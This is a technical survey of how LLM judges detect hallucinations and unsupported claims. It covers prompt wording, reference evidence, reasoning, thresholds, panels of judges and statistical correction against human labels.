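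The neutral version was the ordinary prompt. The conservative version added an instruction to accept a condition only if it was directly observable in the answer, and to reject it if the support was indirect or ambiguous. The permissive version added an instruction to also accept conditions that the answer as a whole reasonably supported, even if it didn't state them word for word. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

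For each item, the researchers measured whether the verdict survived all three rules:

robustness = 1 − (highest verdict − lowest verdict)

Each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. Each item then gets its own score, which is 1 if all three verdicts match and 0 if they don't, so the average score is the share of items on which all three verdicts match.

One study tested two fairly small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on answers from two models in two subjects, for eight settings in total. In seven of them, the most verdicts survived when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. In six, fewer verdicts survived when the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time.

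Scores from 0 to 10 also seemed more robust than yes-or-no verdicts in seven settings, but the measure is biased towards scores. The researchers divided scores by ten before applying the formula, so a judge that gives 5, 6 and 7 under the three rules loses only 0.2, while a judge that changes one verdict from pass to flag loses the full 1.

A judge that ignored the added instructions would keep every verdict, so a high survival rate isn't always good. When support is indirect, a judge should flag the item under the conservative rule and pass it under the permissive rule, so a judge that follows instructions has to change its verdict. Verdicts should stay the same only on items that are clear under every rule, but the survival rate doesn't separate those items from borderline ones.

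Verdicts also depend on the question the judge is asked. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, tested this on responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. The judge wrongly flagged 55.3% of satisfied constraints when asked whether a response was good, which left it to choose its own standard, and 40.5% when asked whether the response satisfied every constraint.

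A judge's standard may also shift from one item to the next. To prevent this, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers to that question. This lowered a measure of how much the judge contradicted itself when the two answers swapped places by 16.1%. Using several differently worded prompts had little effect on the consistency of one small judge, Qwen3-4B. These were preference judgments, but someone checking many claims against one document could likewise settle ambiguities in the criteria beforehand.

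### Lists of error types

Some prompts define hallucination in a sentence, while others list the kinds of error to look for. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, tested whether a list helps. They used Llama 3.3 70B summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Human annotators labelled the errors in the summaries using a new list that included mistakes specific to conversations, such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker or putting an exchange in the wrong order.

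Four judges then looked for hallucinations under four definitions. The basic definition covered anything that contradicted the conversation or added to it. Two others used lists of error types from earlier benchmarks, TofuEval and FineSurE, and the fourth used the new list. All the prompts included worked examples. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries.

| Judge | Basic definition | TofuEval list | FineSurE list | New list |
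|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.4% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.1% | 61.3% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.4% | 63.8% | 57.4% | 61.0% |

Compared with the basic definition, the new list raised the scores of three judges by one to three percentage points and lowered Llama's by more than three. Only about 57 of the summaries were free of hallucinations, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The annotators had also used the new list to produce the labels, so its better results may show only that a judge does better when its prompt contains the annotators' own definition. Ramnath and colleagues report only balanced accuracy, which doesn't show whether the lists made the judges stricter.

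Judges didn't always find an error even when the prompt named its type. When they looked for one type at a time, GPT-5 scored 78% on exchanges in the wrong order but only 55% on changes of meaning, where the other three judges scored between 48% and 52%. The researchers suspect that the judges tolerated small changes that the annotators didn't. If so, the prompt would need to specify how large a change counts as an error.

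A long list of error types may also lead a judge to flag more. In a test on following instructions, Kumar and colleagues found that a list of 25 types raised the share of errors caught by 7.7 percentage points but also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

In another of their experiments, giving the judge a structured list of requirements for the answer had the opposite effect. The judge checked 166 answers against retrieved passages, with and without the list. Averaged over the other features the researchers varied, the list reduced false reports by 3.59 per error-free answer. A reduction this large was possible because the judge ran three times and every complaint from any run counted. Perhaps a list of errors suggests things to complain about, while a list of requirements limits what the judge can report. The two experiments used different tasks, though, and the second result comes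 from a single run of the experiment.

### Labelled examples from the same source

Worked examples produced a much larger gain in FaithJudge, a method that Tamber and colleagues developed. When judging a summary from FaithBench, the model also receives nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations that identify the faulty phrases, the relevant parts of the article and the severity of each error.

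The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy with these examples and its best result from three prompts without them. The test covered only summaries labelled as consistent or as containing an unwanted hallucination, and left out the benign and questionable cases.

| Judge | Best prompt without examples | With labelled examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% | +14.0 |
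| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% | +8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | +13.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 84.0% | +15.2 |

Five of the six judges improved by 9 to 15 points. With the examples, o3-mini missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). Adding more examples made the judge catch noticeably more of the flawed summaries but also raise slightly more false alarms.

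The examples didn't settle the disputed cases. With them, o3-mini flagged 34 of the 84 summaries that annotators had called benign and 38 of the 67 questionable ones.

The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, another set of human-labelled texts, where the comparison was with a single prompt without examples. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses.

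FaithJudge needs labels for each source because its examples include information about that source. If one model misread a passage in an article, another may misread it in the same way, and the annotation points the judge to that passage. Examples from other articles could still show how strict the annotators were, but not which passages in this article are easy to misread. Tamber and colleagues didn't test examples from other articles, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on using examples from the same article.

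FaithJudge needs human-labelled examples for each source text. This suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles and the judge can keep reusing one batch of labels. On FaithBench, FaithJudge's ranking of ten models put six of the 45 pairs in a different order from the human ranking, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard. But a search assistant retrieves new passages for each question. Someone would have to annotate several answers based on those passages before the judge could check the next one, which would take too long for a waiting user. Any annotation mistakes would also end up in the prompt.

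### How much of the source a judge needs

Some systems don't show the judge the source. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't provide enough information. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

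The researchers tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the source on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets. The judges' balanced accuracies were between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Paying for a better model did not make up for a missing source, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Adding the source cut false alarms from 43% to 15% of supported claims. Together with the balanced accuracies, those rates imply that the judges caught 56% to 60% of unsupported claims without the source and 70% to 74% with it.

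Many evaluation systems already have a correct reference summary, which they could give the judge instead. In a test of this approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 632 sentences from news summaries with the same prompt, and only the evidence changed.

| Evidence shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
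| Reference summary | 95% (derived) | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Giving the judge the article prevented most of the false alarms, but adding a correct reference summary brought many of them back. A reference is one of many acceptable summaries, so it leaves out facts that another may properly include. The judge seems to have flagged whatever the reference didn't mention, even when the article supported it. Two further runs with the reference gave similar scores.

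The result was different for questions with one correct answer, where a judge had a balanced accuracy of 91.9% when it saw the reference answer and 85.2% when it saw the supporting facts. The gap is partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy for the judge to accept.

A judge may not need to see the whole source. For the 166 answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge caught 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. False reports rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to fail the standard the researchers had set beforehand. When they removed those sentences and showed the judge the rest of the source, false reports nearly tripled.

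These sources were short, and the test ran once with one judge. On summaries of longer documents, selecting the evidence in advance lowered balanced accuracy from 69.2% to 68.0%. A few selected sentences may be enough to check a claim about a price, but not one that depends on several parts of a document.

Irrelevant material did less damage when the right source was also in the prompt. Mixing the source with up to ten unrelated documents reduced the share of errors caught by two to five percentage points. Replacing the source with one from a different question led the judge to make 20.9 false reports per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.

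Wrong flags also make texts worse if a system acts on them. In a question-answering test, a model revised its answers after feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of correct answers rose by 15.7 percentage points when the judge had seen the supporting facts, but fell by 7.3 points when it had seen only the question and the answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the changes were smaller, a gain of 1.3 points with the facts and a loss of 3.7 without them.

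### Requests for explanations and corrections

Developers often ask a judge to explain its verdict or correct the text, partly hoping this will make it more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that this can make a judge reject far more correct work. Their judges decided whether Python functions met a written description, and each function had a correct and a faulty version.

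The study compared three prompts, keeping the description and the code the same. The first asked only for a verdict, the second for a verdict and an explanation, and the third for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table gives results on the HumanEval set, with false alarms as a share of correct functions and misses as a share of faulty ones.

| Judge | False alarms: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
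|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

With the fullest prompt, every judge wrongly rejected more correct functions and missed fewer faulty ones than when it was asked only for a verdict. GPT-4o missed four fewer faulty functions but wrongly rejected 77 more correct ones. Adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects, since Gemini and Mistral then wrongly rejected slightly fewer correct functions.

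Some of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the fullest prompt in a later experiment. In that set, Claude wrongly rejected 46.0% of the correct functions instead of 36.0%, and Gemini wrongly rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%. Gemini's lower rate is about the same as when it gave only a verdict. The increases for GPT-4o and Llama are too large to explain this way.

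The prompts required the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the judge's written reasons could not have misled it. The request itself apparently made the judge stricter. The fullest prompt required reasons and a fix only if the code failed, which may suggest that failure is likely. Peisakhovsky and colleagues likewise found that judges were stricter when they had to list errors.

The judges often rejected correct code for made-up reasons. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of these rejections by their main reason. In 48%, it was a supposed logic error, often given without an example that would show it. In another 14%, it was failure to meet a requirement that the description didn't contain.

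A proposed fix can still help expose a false alarm. The researchers ran both the original function and the judge's fix through tests, and overruled the judge if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. On HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's false alarms from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its misses rose from zero to 1.8%. A system can't run a summary through tests, but it could discard a flag when the suggested correction leaves the meaning unchanged.

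### Whether the explanation or the verdict comes first

A judge that explains first can use its explanation to reach a verdict, but a mistake in the explanation can also lead to a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared asking for the explanation first, the verdict first, and the verdict alone, using the same answers to medical and scientific questions. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people.

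The judges were more lenient when they gave the verdict before the explanation than when they explained first. They passed more of the criteria that answers met, but also more of those that answers failed. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it was more accurate than explaining first or giving no explanation in five of the eight settings. In seven settings, it also produced explanations that fitted the verdict better than explaining first did. Verdicts given without an explanation were the most repeatable.

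This doesn't establish a general rule. Explaining first made the judges stricter here, but reasoning first made GPT-4 more lenient when it judged summaries of short stories. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges gave more stable verdicts when they first wrote notes that they couldn't change later. The two judges that became stricter were also small models. Whether the explanation or the verdict comes first may matter less for models with built-in reasoning, which can work through a problem before writing the visible answer.

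The number of verdicts in one answer can also affect how lenient a judge is. The smaller of the two judges was more lenient when it judged all the criteria together, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate the source before checking a summary against it. Balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5% and false alarms rose, even though most of the restatements were accurate. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every reported error worked better. This reduced false reports from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors caught fell by only half a percentage point. Each result comes from a single run.

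### A strict and a permissive version of one prompt

The following prompt is an illustration. The verdicts below are the ones that its wording calls for, not results from a model. Suppose that the source has three numbered sentences:

1. The town library closed on Monday after a pipe burst.
2. Staff moved 2,000 books to the school gym.
3. The council expects repairs to take six weeks.

Both versions of the prompt begin and end in the same way:

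> Check the claim against the numbered source sentences. Flag the claim if the source contradicts or does not support it. Ignore style and anything the claim leaves out. [Rule for "supported"] Answer "pass" or "flag", then give the numbers of the relevant sentences and a one-sentence reason.

Only the rule in the middle differs:

- **Strict:** The source supports a claim only if it states the same thing in the same or equivalent words. Do not use inference or general knowledge.
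- **Permissive:** The source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would conclude it from the source and common knowledge, even if the source does not state it.

| Claim | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe forced the library to close. | Flag: the source gives the order of events, not the cause | Pass: the cause is obvious |
| The library will reopen within six weeks. | Flag: the source gives an expected repair time, not a reopening date | Probably pass: a library usually reopens after repairs |
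| The water ruined hundreds of books. | Flag: the source mentions no damage to books | Flag: moving books doesn't mean that any were ruined |

Most readers would accept the claim about the burst pipe, so they would see the strict rule's flag as a false alarm. Switching to the permissive rule would remove that false alarm, but the judge would then probably miss that the claim about reopening turns the council's estimate into a promise.

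A more specific instruction could avoid both errors. The permissive version could also tell the judge to flag any claim that presents an expectation as a certainty. The judge should then flag the claim about reopening and still pass the one about the burst pipe.

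## How reasoning, thresholds and voting change verdicts

A developer can also make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing the prompt, by adjusting the score above which the system flags a claim.

A judge's score is usually the probability it gives to the verdict word. Mulakkayala and colleagues used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) used those of "PASS" and "FAIL", measured after the judge had finished any reasoning. The alternative is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, which works even when a commercial service hides the probabilities.

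### What moving the threshold does

The scores below are invented. Each is a judge's probability that the source doesn't support a claim.

| Score | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

| Threshold | Unsupported claims flagged (of 4) | Supported claims flagged (of 6) |
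|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The judge avoids flagging the supported claim that scored 0.91 only if the threshold is above 0.91, and it then misses three of the four unsupported claims. If that supported claim had scored 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 would have caught three of the four unsupported claims without any false alarms.

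The common default threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a protocol that instead uses the threshold with the best F1 on a separate set of labelled examples. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Because precision depends on how common errors are, a threshold chosen this way may be wrong for texts with fewer errors. Someone with limited time to review flags could instead set a false-alarm rate and measure how many errors the judge catches at that rate.

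### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave it immediately. The judges decided whether answers to questions in six datasets were faithful to a supplied text. The table shows the averages for Lynx-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained to detect hallucinations.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
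| Accuracy at the default threshold | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Hallucinations found with 1% false alarms | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| With 3% false alarms | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| With 5% false alarms | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| With 15% false alarms | 77.9% | 71.6% |

At the default threshold, Lynx-8B with reasoning found 82.9% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged 17.3% of the faithful answers. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, the judge would catch about 41 of them and raise 164 false alarms. If false alarms were held to 1% of the faithful answers, it would raise about ten and catch 18 hallucinations with reasoning or 23 without.

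The averages weight each dataset by size, and the published figures imply that HaluEval accounts for about two thirds of the total. If all six datasets counted equally, Lynx-8B would find 23% of hallucinations with reasoning and 32% without, at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, it did better without reasoning on every dataset, although on two of them it found less than 10% of hallucinations either way.

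The other nine models in the study showed the same pattern on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each found about 1 to 18 percentage points more hallucinations without reasoning. At the default threshold, reasoning made all but the smallest model more accurate.

Some datasets showed the opposite. On questions about COVID-19, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the reasoning model QwQ-32B found 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false-alarm rate at the default threshold was already 2.4%, so few false alarms had to be removed to reach 1%. Reasoning also helps when a check involves calculation. On DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic, Lynx-8B's accuracy was 65.7% with reasoning and 51.0% without, which is about the same as guessing.

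The 1% limit is also hard to apply in practice. Chegini and colleagues found each threshold from the labels of the answers they were testing, but a developer has to set the threshold in advance. Four of the datasets seem to have about 500 faithful answers each, so only about five answers determine each threshold.

### Why reasoning can hurt at a strict threshold

Chegini and colleagues propose that reasoning makes judges overconfident in wrong verdicts. To test this, they interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability that the judge would flag the answer as unfaithful. For faithful answers that Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged, this probability rose steadily, on average, to nearly 1.

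This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers averaged only cases that ended in a flag, where the probability had to finish high whatever the reasoning did in other cases. Extreme scores are a problem only when wrong flags end up among the highest, as in the invented example. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the claims in the same order, some threshold would still separate them equally well. The results at 1% false alarms suggest that wrong flags do end up among the highest scores. This would happen if a judge kept generating arguments for the first possible error it found, as Ahuja and colleagues described for stories.

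Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning may give the benefits of both modes. With equal weights, QwQ-32B found 79.2% of the hallucinations in the COVID-19 answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than in either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues report that the average matched or beat the better mode across the datasets. Averaging takes little more computation than reasoning alone, because the mode without reasoning needs only one extra word of output.

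The study compared token probabilities with stated confidence only on a different task, detecting harmful text. With false alarms limited to 1%, QwQ-32B detected 30.6% of the harmful texts without reasoning and 16.8% with it when scored by token probabilities, compared with 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it when scored by stated confidence. The two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly overall, but models tend to state the same few numbers repeatedly. If a judge states its highest confidence, say 95, for 3% of the harmless texts, the only threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% is one that flags nothing. On several datasets, scoring by stated confidence detected none of the harmful texts at that limit.

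### Using the full range of possible scores

Some judges grade the faithfulness of summaries on a scale of 1 to 5 instead of passing or flagging them. Suppose a judge gives each of two summaries a 60% probability of scoring 4, with the remaining 40% on a score of 5 for the first and 2 for the second. If the system records only the most likely score, both summaries get a 4, even though the second was much more likely to get a low score.

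Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, keep this information by calculating the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

The first summary now gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, and the second gets 3.2. The method also uses a 100-point scale for scoring, then converts the result back to the original scale.

The probabilities of the scores must add up to 1. A model always gives some probability to words that aren't scores, and an earlier method, G-Eval, leaves this share out of the sum. If 10% of the probability went to other words, the first summary would get 3.96 instead of 4.4. TrustJudge rescales the probabilities with

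P(s) = exp(ℓ(s)) / Σ exp(ℓ(k))

where ℓ(s) is the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer s, and the sum covers every allowed answer k. (The formula printed in the paper puts probabilities where the logits should be, which would pull every result towards the middle of the scale. The accompanying text describes logits.)

Wang and colleagues tested TrustJudge on the general quality of answers, not on agreement with a source. They counted how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. With TrustJudge instead of ordinary scores, the rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. The G-Eval method reduced the rates to 15.8% and 23.2%, so most of the gain came from using the probabilities, which both methods do.

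Part of the improvement also comes from how conflicts are counted. Two answers with the same score count as a conflict if the judge prefers one in a direct comparison, and whole-number scores often tie. Expected scores rarely tie, so using them removes many of these conflicts, whether or not the judge has become more accurate.

Using the expected score doesn't help a judge with only two verdicts, because if a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the expected score is just the probability of a flag. It is useful for graded scores, but calculating it requires the probability of every possible score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) requested the five most likely tokens at each step from GPT-5.4, but the service returned only one.

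### Flagging when either judge flags, or only when both do

With two judges, a system can flag a claim if either judge flags it or only if both do. Suppose that each judge wrongly flags 6% of supported claims, about the rate for GPT-5 on VeriGray. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rates for the two rules are

either flags: 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%

both flag: 0.06² = 0.36%

The second figure is too optimistic if the judges make the same mistakes. If p is each judge's false-alarm rate and r is the correlation between their errors, then

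both flag = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

either flags = 2p − (both flag)

With the average correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, 2.6% of supported claims would be wrongly flagged by both judges, about seven times the rate if the judges were independent. The table also shows the effect on unsupported claims, assuming each judge catches 70% of them and the same correlation applies.

| Rule | Supported claims flagged: independent | Supported claims flagged: correlated | Unsupported claims flagged: independent | Unsupported claims flagged: correlated |
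|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 6% | 6% | 70% | 70% |
| Either flags | 11.6% | 9.4% | 91% | 83% |
| Both flag | 0.36% | 2.6% | 49% | 57% |

When judges' errors are correlated, both rules perform more like a single judge. Kohli's figure covers every kind of error on a task with three possible answers, so the correlation between false alarms alone may differ.

Neither rule can correct the verdict on a claim that both judges get wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with pplx, which it classes as a "decision model" rather than a generative judge. Both were wrong on the same 4% to 13% of items, depending on the type of hallucination.

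Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY used the either-flags rule to label 171 summaries of invented financial texts. GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and a summary counted as hallucinated if the model flagged it either time. Since both verdicts came from the same model, the rule couldn't catch errors that GPT-4.1 consistently misses.

The rule also keeps every false alarm from both runs, which matters because the researchers used the labels as the correct answers when testing other detectors. Those detectors, which don't look at the source, did poorly on the summaries. On summaries written by GPT-4.1-mini, the best one ranked a hallucinated summary above a clean one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to confusing names and figures that the model reproduced wrongly but confidently, though wrong labels could be another reason.

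Masimov and colleagues found that the either-flags rule can greatly increase the number of errors caught when single runs miss most of them. Single runs caught between 36% and 41% of errors, while counting a flag from any of three runs caught between 71% and 80%. They also tried a stricter rule that required flags from at least three of four versions of their checker. This caught 38 of the 59 cases their audit had confirmed, and about half of its flags were right. The audit covered only questions that had received a flag, so the true share of errors caught may be lower.

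*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an AI medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, required two flags without running both judges on every answer. Lynx-70B first checked all 2,989 answers, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were right, depending on the version of the assistant. It often flagged answers for being incomplete or for refusing to respond. GPT-5 then reviewed only the flagged answers and sorted them by type of problem. An answer counted as hallucinated only if GPT-5 found a contradiction or an unsupported addition.

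The second judge has much less to read in this arrangement, but it cannot catch errors that the first one missed. The study goes too far in arguing that the judges share no blind spots with the assistant because they come from different model families. Kohli and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* both found that judges from different families still share errors.

Requiring a second judge to confirm each flag also affects some judges much more than others. In the dental hygiene study, DeShong and colleagues found that at least one of the other four judges confirmed 96% of Gemma's flags, 88% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Requiring confirmation specifically from a lenient judge such as Granite would remove nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags.

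### Larger panels

With more than two judges, the usual rule is a majority vote. Kohli compared the majority verdict of nine judges with the best single judge on three sets of sentence pairs or short stories. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the first set, against 71.8% for the best single judge, but it did worse on the other two sets (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Giving more weight to the more accurate judges helped little. Even with access to the correct answers, such methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

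A panel can still protect against choosing a poor judge, which is useful when there are no human labels to show which judge is best. On the first set, the nine judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the panel did as well as the best judge and clearly better than the worst. If human labels are available, it may be better to pick one good judge and save the cost of running the other eight.

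### Google's panel of judges from several companies

FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark for answers based on long documents, averages its judges' scores instead of taking a vote. In the first version, Jacovi and colleagues used one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each judge passed or flagged every response, and a model's score was the average of the three pass rates. A response that only one judge flagged therefore lost a third of its credit.

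The researchers tested seven prompts for each judge on 402 human-labelled responses. The table shows the results with the prompt they chose for each judge.

| Judge | Flawed responses missed | Good responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

The judges differed in strictness. On the public half of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of GPT-4o's responses, while GPT-4o passed 71.7% of its own responses.

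Jacovi and colleagues used several companies' models as judges because a judge may favour its own writing. They found that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. If this means percentage points, it adds only about one point to a model's final score, because each judge's verdicts count for a third of the score. That could still change a close ranking, since the top two models were 0.7 points apart. A company without a judge on the panel would be at a similar disadvantage. However, GPT-4o's own verdicts placed it only fifth of nine models on the public prompts and third on the private ones.

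The benchmark uses a different rule for responses that avoid the user's request, such as a vague sentence that says almost nothing. It disqualifies such a response only if all three judges agree, which lets some unhelpful responses through but makes wrongful disqualification less likely.

The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different prompt, which made GPT-5 much stricter. In a test on 320 responses labelled by people, the published figures imply that GPT-5 caught 19 of the 68 flawed responses with the old prompt and 46 with the new one. The number of good responses it wrongly flagged rose from 18 to 69 out of 252.

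Averaging two judges doesn't cancel their errors if both are too strict. People accepted 79% of those 320 responses. With the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% and GPT-5 passed 64%, so averaging them would have given a score of 70%.

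## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its results

If all the judges on a panel are too strict, the panel can't correct for it, but a sample of human labels can show how far off their pass rate is and how to adjust it.

People first label a sample of the texts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then checks the same sample with the model version, prompt and number of runs that it uses everywhere else. Comparing the two gives

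q1 = share of good items that the judge passes

q0 = share of bad items that the judge flags

so the false-alarm rate is 1 − q1, and the share of bad items missed is 1 − q0. Small samples measure these rates only roughly. If a judge flags 5 out of 100 good claims, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

Both rates affect comparisons between systems. If two systems' true error rates differ by some amount, the difference in their flag rates will be

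reported difference = (q0 + q1 − 1) × true difference

provided that the judge treats both systems alike. Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. With q0 and q1 both at 0.8, a true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to six.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, the share of violations caught minus the share of other responses wrongly flagged, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order. In one of their safety tests, 8.3% of the responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, while another caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

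### The correction formula

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of good items. The judge rightly passes a share q1 of the good items and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so the share it passes overall is

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

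Solving for θ gives the corrected share:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a judge checks claims about short stories, and 95% of the claims are good. The judge often mistakes a fair inference for an error, so it passes only 75% of the good claims, but it flags 95% of the bad ones. It passes 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 71.5% of the claims, which makes more than a quarter of them look wrong. The formula recovers the true share:

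(0.715 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.665 / 0.70 = 95%

The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which flags are false alarms, so it doesn't help a system that deletes or rewrites flagged claims.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share depends on three estimates, and each adds to its variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

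Here n is the number of items judged, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of items that people labelled bad and good. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary pass and one imaginary flag to each labelled group, so that a judge with no errors in a tiny sample doesn't look perfect.

Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term. In the story example, with 10,000 judged claims and labels for 100 good and 100 bad ones, the margin is about ±11.6 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from uncertainty about q1, because most of the claims are good.

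Labelling more good items would therefore help more than labelling more bad ones. Lee and colleagues propose the split

m0 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)] × m1

using a pilot sample of, say, ten items of each kind to get rough values of q0 and q1. For 200 labels in the story example, the rule gives about 170 good claims and 30 bad ones, which cuts the margin to 8.9 points. The rule is an approximation for judges that make few errors.

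Nobody knows which claims are bad until someone labels them, so if 5% are bad, people would have to label about 600 to find 30 bad ones. A random sample of 200 would contain about 190 good claims and 10 bad ones, and the formula gives it a margin of 8.5 points. That is enough to estimate the total, but ten bad claims are too few to establish how many errors the judge misses.

In simulations with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged items, the corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone almost never did.

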